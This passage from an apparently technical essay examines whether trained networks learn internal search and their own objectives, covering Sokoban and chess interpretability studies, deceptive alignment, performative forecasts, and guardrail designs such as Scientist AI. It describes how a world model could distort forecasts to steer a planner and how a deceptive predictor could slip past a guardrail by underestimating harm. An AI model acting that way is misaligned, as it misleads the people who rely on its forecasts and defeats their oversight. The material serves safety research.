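To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They altered its activations so that the probes stopped detecting a plan to take the short path and detected a plan to start on the long one instead. The agent then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the changes succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Comparable changes based on untrained probes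 succeeded in roughly 30% of cases for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's route.

Taufeeque and Quirke's group found that a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these circles disappeared. The circling apparently gave the network time to improve its plan before a push it could not undo.

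Yet the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They had found a plan that controlled the agent's behaviour, but no alternative plans held at the same time and no number that represented how good each plan was.

Some of the same researchers changed their minds after examining the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 sets of activations, which they call path channels, that record future movements. For instance, a strong activation on a square in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will move right. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other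 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

The network first marks a square or two beside each box and target. Learned weights then extend each route a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it. Where routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but the one with slightly stronger activations then eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections that let the routes suppress each other, both remained.

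This network is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-optimizer than the agents in the earlier experiments with games and gridworlds were, and Taufeeque and Tucker's group say it shows that such agents exist. It contains candidate plans and a process that chooses among them. The evidence for a separate objective is weaker. The same activations represent both the route and, on the researchers' interpretation, its value. The training reward fell by 0.1 with every step, but the activations contain no measure of a route's length, so they do not reproduce that reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because it tends to connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

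They describe the discrepancy as benign, and in ordinary levels it is. But it shows that training can produce a search that gives nearly the right answers without containing the criterion used to reward it. The interventions in all three studies changed the agent's moves and routes, but none isolated a component that represents "boxes on targets" and replaced it so that the same search pursued a different goal. There may be no such component, since the tendency to connect boxes to targets could be spread through the weights that start and extend the routes.

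These networks had no built-in planner. They support what Hubinger and colleagues wrote about diversity, capacity and memory, but they cannot show whether a planner would have made the learned search weaker or prevented it. (Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without a recurrent memory, so memory may help without being necessary.)

### Look-ahead in a network trained for tree search

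Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, has a built-in search. The search examines possible continuations, using one output of a neural network, the policy, to suggest moves to explore and another to estimate who will win. The policy output learns to predict how much the search will explore each move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version trained on an earlier model's searches. They switched the search off and examined the network alone, which takes one position as input and immediately assigns a probability to every legal move. The network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

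"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" looks for signs that Leela Chess Zero's network considers later moves. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, chosen from 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move. In the simplest case, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move, which justifies the first. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

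Jenner and colleagues tested this by making a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, and running the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. When they did this in a late layer for the square where the third move would end, the network's confidence in the correct first move fell on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent on average to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

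They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the strength of this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero substantially lowered the network's confidence in the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

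Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Jenner's group selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely to be useful, so their figures don't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary games.

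Leela is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, that a network will not learn to look ahead if a programmed search already does so. Leela's training even suggests that a built-in search could make a learned one more useful. The network has to predict the result of a search without running that search. The deeper the search, the harder its result may be to predict from the appearance of the board, and the more the network might gain by working out some of the moves itself. LeCun's Mode-1 policy, which imitates a planner, would be in a similar position.

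The Leela results do not rule out the more cautious suggestion that built-in search reduces learned search. Testing it would require training matching networks with and without a planner and comparing how much search each learns. None of the Sokoban or Leela studies did this, so we don't know whether a chess network trained without the tree search would have learned more or less look-ahead than Leela's did.

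A later study makes it harder to say what goal, if any, Leela's network has. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

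The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from Jenner's group, they found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers also found that later layers put more weight on keeping the player's own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats.

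They then altered the activations just before the final layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a separate set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the moves found by look-ahead, though they do not know exactly how the network implements that preference.

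The training objective doesn't explain the failures, because it would have rewarded the network for choosing the correct move. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the lost puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to that move. They think the network probably never encountered these positions in training and carried over a habit that had worked well in more common ones. The result resembles goal misgeneralization, but nobody has shown that the network searches for ways to achieve safety as a goal. Its preference for safety may instead be a bias that acts on the results of a search.

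The network also estimates the probability of winning from any position. In 97% of the lost puzzles, its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A policy that simply searched for the move with the best estimated outcome should have chosen the correct move in those puzzles. Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to identify an objective that governs its choices.

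## Whether a learned world model can contain an optimizer with its own objective

Leela's network proposes chess moves, so a bias inside it directly affects which moves Leela chooses. A world model does not propose actions, and according to the fifth premise of the argument for written objectives, it only makes predictions. Critics doubt this premise because whatever controls the predictions also has a good deal of control over the plan.

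A world model could involve goals or optimization in three ways, and only one of them would defeat a written objective as critics fear. The first is representing another agent's goal. Suppose someone else is walking around the maze looking for coffee. A good world model has to represent what she is looking for, or it will mispredict where she will be in ten steps. Her goal is information about her, like the colour of her coat.

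A model might also run an optimization to improve its forecasts. For example, it could try several guesses about how slippery the floor is, keep the one that best fits the agent's last few steps, and use it to predict the next. The model would then be a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But if its mesa-objective were poor, the forecasts would simply get worse, and the agent would bump into walls.

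The danger is that the model might select predictions for their effects. For example, it might predict that a corridor is blocked because that prediction will send the agent elsewhere, even though nothing in the data suggests an obstacle.

### How a forecast could redirect the planner

Let $C(a)$ be the cost that plan $a$ would really have under the written objective, and let $b(a)$ be the amount by which the model's forecast distorts it. The planner ranks plans by $C(a)+b(a)$. It therefore prefers some other plan $a'$ to the best plan $a^*$ when

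$$b(a^*)-b(a')\;>\;C(a')-C(a^*)$$

In the test maze, going straight to the blue door costs 4, while visiting the red object first costs 8. To steer the agent to the red object, a model has to change the predicted difference between these costs by more than 4. It could predict a second door just behind the red object, 3 steps from the start. The detour then appears to cost 3, so even a flawless planner with a correct written cost heads the wrong way. The planner replans after every step, but it uses the same model, which can repeat the false prediction until the camera shows a bare wall.

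If two plans score nearly the same on the written objective, a tiny distortion in the model's forecasts is enough to determine which one the agent chooses. Distortions can also be rare. A model that adds an error of 5 to one forecast in 10,000 raises its average error by only 0.0005, which its designers might never notice. They wouldn't find the error by reading the written objective either.

An ordinary mistake could misdirect the agent in the same way once, but if the world model contained an optimizer, its mistakes in unrelated situations would lead toward the same result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the behavioural signature of an intention, in which a system reliably produces an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it.

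Further training on the agent's own experience may not correct such forecasts. If the model predicts that a corridor is blocked, the planner avoids it, and the agent never collects the data that would show it is open. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy, traces the problem to a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that choosing between actions based on forecasts about each one cannot guarantee the best action. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can still obtain accurate forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen. For a planner, this would mean occasionally carrying out plans it expects to go badly, which is dangerous if one of them leads into a lift shaft.

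### The argument that training could produce such a model

The case for the risk starts from the fact that designers cannot directly train a network to have a good model of the world. Instead, they train it to predict something measurable, such as the next camera image or the hidden part of a video, and hope that a network that predicts well has learned how the world works. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Early in training, it therefore tends to produce shallow rules that reduce error quickly, such as "things keep moving the way they were moving". Some of these rules may survive because they have already removed the errors that would have led the network to learn better ones. The finished network would then contain shallow rules for making predictions as well as a model of the world.

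Habits of this kind are not optimizers. The argument that an optimizer might develop relies on brevity. A method for finding paths can be shorter than a list of every turn. Similarly, a problem-solver that works out details of the world as needed might be shorter than a detailed stored model, so training might favour it. Such a problem-solver could have almost any final goal and still predict well, as long as predicting well served that goal. There would then be many possible misdirected problem-solvers but roughly one accurate model.

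Two of the conditions that discourage learned search also make this step less likely. The problem-solver would be slower than a stored model, and gradient descent might not reach it through small improvements. The problem-solver would also have only the current input, while training used the whole dataset. The network's weights could, however, supply some of what the network learned in training.

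Predicting people raises the risk further, because people plan, and a network may learn to plan in order to predict them. Bengio and colleagues add that a language model trained only to predict text may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. In the most extreme version of this worry, a model simulates a clever person who suspects she lives in a simulation and tries to take control of the computer running it.

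The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the argument from brevity to an extreme case, an idealized predictor that uses every computer program consistent with the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight. Some short programs might describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve, because simple laws can produce complicated inhabitants. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere was making predictions in this way. They could then supply correct forecasts until their program had gained a lot of weight, and a false one when an important decision depended on it. Researchers call this the *malign prior* argument, where a prior is the weight each hypothesis has before any data arrive.

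No computer can run Christiano's predictor, and a real network does far too little calculation per forecast to simulate a universe. The more modest, practical concern is that a network might contain a compact optimizer with its own goal, which predicts accurately during training because training would otherwise change it. This is known as *deceptive alignment*, and good performance in training is no evidence against it.

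### Why training on prediction may be safer

Some researchers are moderately optimistic about world models that learn only from prediction errors. One reason is that, in most such training, the right answer is fixed before the network guesses. A language model guesses the next word of an existing text, and V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from recorded video. The guess cannot change the answer, so training does not reward the network for influencing it.

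Contrast this with a program that forecasts share prices while traders secretly watch its predictions and buy whenever it expects a fall. Many of the predicted falls turn into rises, and training corrects the program each time. Its predictions of rises seldom need correcting. Gradually, the program stops predicting falls, although it has no goal concerning share prices. Designers can avoid this by keeping the forecasts away from anyone who might act on them, or by including people's reactions among the things the model predicts. (A learned critic does not have the same protection, because it often learns from what happens after the agent has acted on its estimates.)

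Another reason for optimism is that backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change, does nothing to refine a trick that exploits a hardware fault. Suppose a network's memory accesses happen to flip neighbouring bits on the chip, a real fault known as row hammer, and this makes the recorded error smaller. Let $f(\theta)$ be the error that the training program is supposed to calculate for weights $\theta$, and $F(\theta)$ the number that actually ends up in memory. Backpropagation applies the rules of calculus to the intended operations, so it follows the slope of $f$ rather than that of $F$. A method that tried random changes and kept those with the lowest recorded error would follow $F$, so it would preserve and improve the trick. Backpropagation is not complete protection, since a corruption that lowers the recorded error could still persist by chance.

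The structure of the world model may also help. Designers could store it as a web of concepts and relations that a fixed, hand-written algorithm reads and edits. A data structure like this runs no calculations by itself, and it has fewer places where an unintended calculation could go unnoticed than a neural network with 200 layers. Large neural networks like those in V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA lack this advantage.

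The optimists expect a good predictor to contain a kind of optimizer, one that searches through ways of processing its data. They see no danger in this as long as each step serves only later steps of the same calculation. Such a search would run the same way on a computer cut off from the outside world. The danger begins when the network performs a step for its expected effect on the outside world. A factory robot trained by reward has to plan in the outside world to do its job, so the simplest successful network might be a planner with the wrong goal. A network that predicts recorded video doesn't need this ability, so one without it should be simpler and predict equally well.

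Critics reply that training selects networks for simplicity and accuracy, and neither guarantees that a network is harmless. Training can favor a network for reasons unrelated to its effects on the world, and the network can still choose its outputs for those effects afterwards. The disagreement is about whether planning in the real world requires extra machinery. If a network already predicts people and searches through strategies, combining the two might require little more. Both sides acknowledge that they are relying on intuition on this question.

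### Gradient descent inside a transformer

There is experimental evidence that networks trained only to predict can learn to optimize. The clearest comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict artificial sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$. In the simplest task, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix $W$, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new random $W$, so the network cannot memorize it and has to estimate it from the vectors received so far.

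Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network does this by gradient descent, without changing its own weights. It forms a guess $\Phi$ about the matrix and improves the guess from layer to layer so as to reduce

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

This sum, which measures how badly the guess fits the steps already seen, is a mesa-objective. The base objective was the error in predicting the next vector, and nobody programmed the network to fit a matrix first.

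The evidence is strongest for a simplified network with a single layer, whose trained weights carry out one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In deeper simplified networks, the researchers replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (a unit that combines information from different positions in the sequence) with a formula that has only 16, and lost almost no accuracy. But they found this formula hard to interpret and could not match it exactly to their theory. In standard transformers with 3 and 7 layers, prediction error fell over the course of a sequence in almost the same way as it did for 3 and 7 steps of the proposed algorithm. This match is stronger evidence because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

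A rival explanation is that transformers look up the most similar earlier vectors and copy what came next. This method becomes much less accurate as the vectors get longer, whereas fitting a matrix stays almost as accurate. In trained networks with long enough vectors, every attention layer after the first could be replaced by a linear one with little loss in performance, which fits the gradient descent account better than the look-up account. But these sequences are far simpler than language, and the researchers say more work is needed to characterize the phenomenon outside their controlled setting. Matching an algorithm's accuracy also doesn't prove that a complicated network is following that algorithm.

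Even if their account is right, the optimizer searches a very narrow range of options. It adjusts the entries of a matrix to fit past data, and it does not compare forecasts by what would happen after someone received them.

One test shows what happens when this mesa-objective fails off-distribution. The researchers gave the networks a list of separate examples, each an input followed by its output. In training, every item had led to the next, so the networks treated this list the same way. With 10 examples, they would fit the 10 correct links and also 9 false ones, from each output to the next example's input. Their predictions briefly got worse before improving, and never became as good as they could have been. Adding a learned separator between the examples helped considerably. The mesa-objective was literally misaligned, and it made the forecasts less accurate, as the optimists would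 expect.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Accuracy alone can give a predictor a reason to influence the world if its forecasts affect the events they describe. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ that a bank will fail, nervous depositors read it, and the bank then fails with probability $0.1+0.8p$. The only honest forecast is 0.5, because it is the only one that remains true after publication. But the expected squared error is $0.1+0.6p-0.6p^2$, which is highest, at 0.25, for the honest forecast and lowest, at 0.1, for a forecast of 0 or 1. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should therefore announce certain failure or certain survival, since either makes the bank's fate more predictable.

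Better scoring can only partly solve this problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate once published. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to a fixed point as they like. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In its toy simulations, the error was often greater than 5–10%. Accuracy after publication isn't enough either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can shape events until its predictions match the distribution of outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them.

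A planner's world model has an advantage here, because it only has to predict what would follow from a given action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a stylized epidemic. A forecast of many Covid cases leads the government to impose distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, so cases rise. Neither forecast can be right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if they affect the world solely through the chosen action, so this would not cover a model whose forecasts people also read and respond to. It also doesn't correct false forecasts about actions the planner never takes.

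*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses simple tests to check whether a learner discovers that it can influence its own data. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions in any single round are zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all variation from the first in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25.

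Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because it responds only to the error in the current round. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often began to manipulate the next round. The measure of success had not changed, but the outer loop compared learners after their own earlier predictions had already helped or hurt them.

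In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating reduces its present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues set up the agent to care only about the present reward, so it should never cooperate. Yet in 3 of 5 runs, an agent trained without any outer loop by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. Q-learning therefore estimated cooperation to be as valuable as defection, and the agent gave up present reward for future reward without needing foresight.

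Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another, mostly prevented both failures. The same remedy failed in a more complex simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the audience toward a single type of reader faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommenders were right over 60% of the time, and less change when they were weaker.

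These environments were built to reward influence, and the experiments did not test whether the learners contained a search process. But the results show that training on prediction errors is not a sufficient safeguard. Suppose designers train ten world models on recorded video, install each in a robot, and keep the one whose robot performs best. Every model learned from fixed data, but the designers' choice favors models whose forecasts affected the world in ways that helped the robot perform well.

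### Acting only when the hypotheses agree

Another approach accepts that some hypotheses about the world may be malign and tries to limit what they can do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed it for a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The program keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and weights them by how well they have predicted her so far. It takes a hypothesis seriously if its weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\Pi^\alpha$ is the set of these hypotheses, the program takes action $a$ with probability

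$$\pi^i(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a)$$

Because of the minimum, these probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the program asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two hypotheses, one correct and one malign, both predict "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1. Because they agree, the program acts without help. Then the malign hypothesis reverses its prediction at a critical moment. The minimum is now 0.1 for each action, so the program asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.8. It still goes right by itself with probability 0.1, the same probability the correct hypothesis assigns to that action. A malign hypothesis can therefore cause delay, but it can't make the program more likely to take an action by itself than the correct hypothesis predicts.

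Cohen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses. The program recommends restaurants to fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly one recommendation in 25, and no client left. They also proved that the requests become rare over time and that events that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the program acts.

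The minimum matters even more when a planner is involved. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses an optimizer that has to stay close to a predictor of trusted behaviour. If the predictor averages over all its hypotheses, the optimizer can exploit obscure possibilities that the average does not quite rule out, and a planner that examines a million routes is the sort of optimizer that would find one. A cautious predictor that takes the minimum instead prevents this.

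The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses is correct and that the program can keep track of a large number of them. Gradient descent satisfies neither assumption. It produces a single network, and if that network is deceptive, there is no honest one to compare it with. Designers could train several networks from different random starting points, but large networks trained by the same procedure tend to behave alike, so they might all be wrong at the same time. Another suggestion is to train one network on a huge variety of artificial worlds and reward it for declining to answer when the evidence is ambiguous. Critics doubt that this would produce a useful model of the real world without further training on real data. The dates and news in such data could let a deceptive network work out whether it was still in training.

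### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the safest form of AI would have no goals. Its proposal, Scientist AI, is the most detailed attempt so far to make a predictor that only predicts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and his 2026 paper with Richardson and colleagues describes the design more formally. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Separate code, called the scaffold, holds any goals and chooses actions. The two parts resemble a world model and a planner with a written objective.

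Before the Predictor is trained, a processing stage rewrites most texts as records of who said what. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer claimed in March that this drug is safe". The stage reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. To explain the manufacturer's claim, the Predictor has to consider whether the drug is safe, along with other possible explanations. When a text expresses a wish to avoid being switched off, the Predictor should treat the wish as a fact about the writer and not imitate it. Bengio and colleagues specify what this stage has to achieve but do not give a finished algorithm.

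The other part, *consequence-invariant training*, addresses the kind of problem Krueger and colleagues found. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and no signal may reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Designers may not choose between versions by how well those versions performed in use. If designers later record the effects of a prediction, those observations can go only into the dataset for a future training run. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing its own answers. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold chooses among them by criteria that people have written and checked.

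The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the risks, and the system goes ahead only if they are below a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it does nothing. If the probability of harm is 1% with the patch and 0.1% without it, the difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block the patch. The original proposal blocks an action if any plausible reading of the safety rules gives too high a probability of breaking them, which makes it cautious in much the same way as the imitator that takes a minimum. *AI Safety* also recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks on the whole system.

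A deceptive Predictor could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce one. They consider harms that would require many coordinated underestimates, and prove that under their assumptions

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all possible Predictors are grouped by their training error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous before training has favoured any Predictor. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a billion instead, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

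They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because random networks rarely make errors that fit together into a plan, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because nothing in training rewards such errors. They apply the same reasoning to a mesa-optimizer inside the Predictor, which would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors or reveal its aims in the system's explanations of its answers. They concede that an optimizer could rely on internal representations that never appear in those explanations.

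The guarantee also has acknowledged limits. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, several Predictors interacting, or the safety of an agent built around the Predictor. It also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so a danger the data don't reveal could get past the guardrail.

The argument from brevity is the strongest challenge to the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. A thousand coordinated errors are extremely improbable if each has to arise separately, but a single compact optimizer could produce them all. Training that favours compact networks could then make dangerous Predictors much more common than they were at the start, without ever rewarding harm. The theorem assumes that any such increase is limited. This makes the dispute about predictors precise, but whether the assumption holds for real networks depends on what gradient descent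 tends to find.

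## How learned critics and policies can change what the planner pursues

Even with an accurate world model, the planner would have more plans than it can examine. The million or so 10-step plans in the maze were manageable, but looking 20 steps ahead would mean scoring about a trillion. Go, a board game that researchers often use to test planners, has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions.

Practical planners therefore stop each plan after a fixed number of steps and add a critic's estimate of the cost still to come. Many also use a learned policy, whose output is then called a *policy prior*, to decide which plans to examine first. The critic and the policy both come from training, so habits from the training mazes can affect the agent's choices again.

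### A critic that has only met red doors

A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead and then relies on a critic minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} C(s_t)+\hat V(s_H)$$

Here $C$ is the written cost and $\hat V(s_H)$ is the critic's estimate of the cost that remains after the last predicted state. If a plan finishes the task within $H$ steps, no cost remains, so the second term is zero. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but replaces costs with rewards and discounts later rewards.

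In the test maze, the blue door is 4 steps from the agent, the red object is 2 steps away in another direction, and each step adds 1 to the cost. Suppose the critic learned from mazes where every door was red and nothing else was. Squares not next to a door in those mazes were typically about 8 steps from one. The critic therefore predicts a remaining cost of 1 next to anything red and 8 everywhere else. The world model's predictions are all correct, and the written cost is unchanged.

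With $H=3$, the plan that heads for the door stops one step short of it. Its written cost is 3 and the critic adds 8, for a total of 11. The plan that walks to the red object and waits there also has a written cost of 3, but the critic adds only 1, for a total of 4, so the agent goes to the red object. An accurate critic would have added 1 to the door plan and 6 to the red-object plan, since the door is 6 steps from the red object, and the agent would have chosen the door.

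Adding one step of search, so that $H=4$, changes the goal the agent appears to pursue. The first plan reaches the door, so the planner doesn't need the critic and the total is 4. Waiting by the red object now scores 5, so the agent takes the door.

The horizon the planner needs also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent starts beside the red object, a planner with $H=4$ or $H=5$ will keep it there, because every plan that leaves ends on a square where the critic predicts 8. The planner needs $H=6$ to find the door from that spot. Testers who always started the agent within 4 steps of a door could see a planner with $H=4$ succeed every time and never learn that it can steer the agent toward red objects.

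This critic has no mesa-objective, because a fixed rule that responds to redness could produce its estimates without any search. But its mistakes consistently favour the same outcome, so it has a learned preference, and the planner minimizes the written cost plus that preference. Supporters of written objectives might call this preference a false belief about where doors are. The distinction matters if the agent keeps learning, because each step it waits beside the red object adds to the recorded cost, and further training would raise the critic's estimate until the agent left. If the designers have frozen the critic, the agent will wait there indefinitely.

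### How planning finds and preserves a critic's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the lowest total, so it tends to pick plans whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans all have the same true cost, and the critic's errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks cheapest will on average look about 3.2 cheaper than it is. With a million plans, the figure rises to about 4.9, although the critic is no worse than before. (Similar plans tend to share errors, so the effect in a real agent would usually be smaller.)

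Byrnes makes this point about LeCun's critic in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The critic has to judge new plans from past costs, but an agent able to invent new technology could consider plans unlike anything in its experience. The agent would then actively seek out strange plans for which the critic wrongly predicts a low cost.

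Errors of this kind can be large. Lin and colleagues studied TD-MPC2, a planning algorithm for simulated robots, and compared its critic's estimates with the rewards the learned policy collected. The critic overestimated by 15% for a simple hopping robot and by 231% for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it overestimated by 746% on one task and 2,159% on another.

Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch in training. The critic estimates how well the learned policy would do, but the planner chooses the actions that produce the training data. The planner avoids many places where the policy would go, so the critic's mistakes about those places go uncorrected. In a toy example, an agent that starts on the left of a small map looks one step ahead, finds a route to an ending worth 10 points and never visits the other ending, which the critic overrates. When the agent starts on the right,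 it follows the uncorrected estimate to the wrong ending. An agent that only followed the critic would have gone to the overrated ending early and discovered the mistake. Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by training the policy to stay close to the planner's past actions, which greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks.

A critic can also undervalue good plans. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test in which TD-MPC2 critics estimated values while a stronger agent controlled a running dog. The critic trained without the planner gave almost the same low value to every episode, which suggests that its training data had not included such good running. The error was much smaller for the critic trained with the planner, which tries many random action sequences.

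The critic's errors in both studies look like plain errors. Neither study shows that they favoured a particular outcome, as the critic's errors do in the maze. But the studies show that a planner doesn't automatically correct its critic, and may even prevent the experiences that would correct it.

### How a policy prior hides plans from the planner

AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, uses its policy to guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each position $s$, it next explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

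$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the move's value, $P(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has visited it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that inherited most of its search. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. When the search ends, the agent is most likely to play the moves it visited most.

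Suppose two moves have the same value, but the policy gives the first a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.001. After $n$ visits to the first move and none to the second, the second term of the formula is $c\times0.999\sqrt n/(1+n)$ for the first move and $c\times0.001\sqrt n$ for the second. The search doesn't try the second move until $1+n$ exceeds 999, after about 1,000 visits to the first. If it starts by assuming that the second move is worse by 0.1, it takes about 6,000 visits. A planner that stops after 600 visits never examines the second move, however high the result would have scored under the written objective.

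The prior doesn't make a bad plan look better, and its influence fades as the search continues, because the formula keeps raising the score of a neglected move. But He and colleagues cite a proof that a search with a limited budget approximates a compromise between finding high values and staying close to the policy. In that case, the third premise of the argument for written objectives, that the planner ranks plans by predicted cost alone, is only approximately true.

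The prior may contain a learned preference, depending on the policy. Leela Chess Zero's policy seems to prefer safe moves, but its full search still favoured the winning moves that the policy rejected. A prior can therefore be biased without determining the final choice.

### Copying the planner into a fast policy

Designers can save more time by training a policy to imitate the planner (*distillation*) and then letting the policy act alone, as LeCun's actor does in Mode-1. In the red-door mazes, a planner with a correct door test walks to the door every time, and the door is always red. A policy could copy those walks equally well by learning to head for doors or by learning to head for red things. Copying therefore brings back the ambiguity that the written objective had removed. In the test maze, the policy might walk straight to the red object without any part of the agent computing a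 cost.

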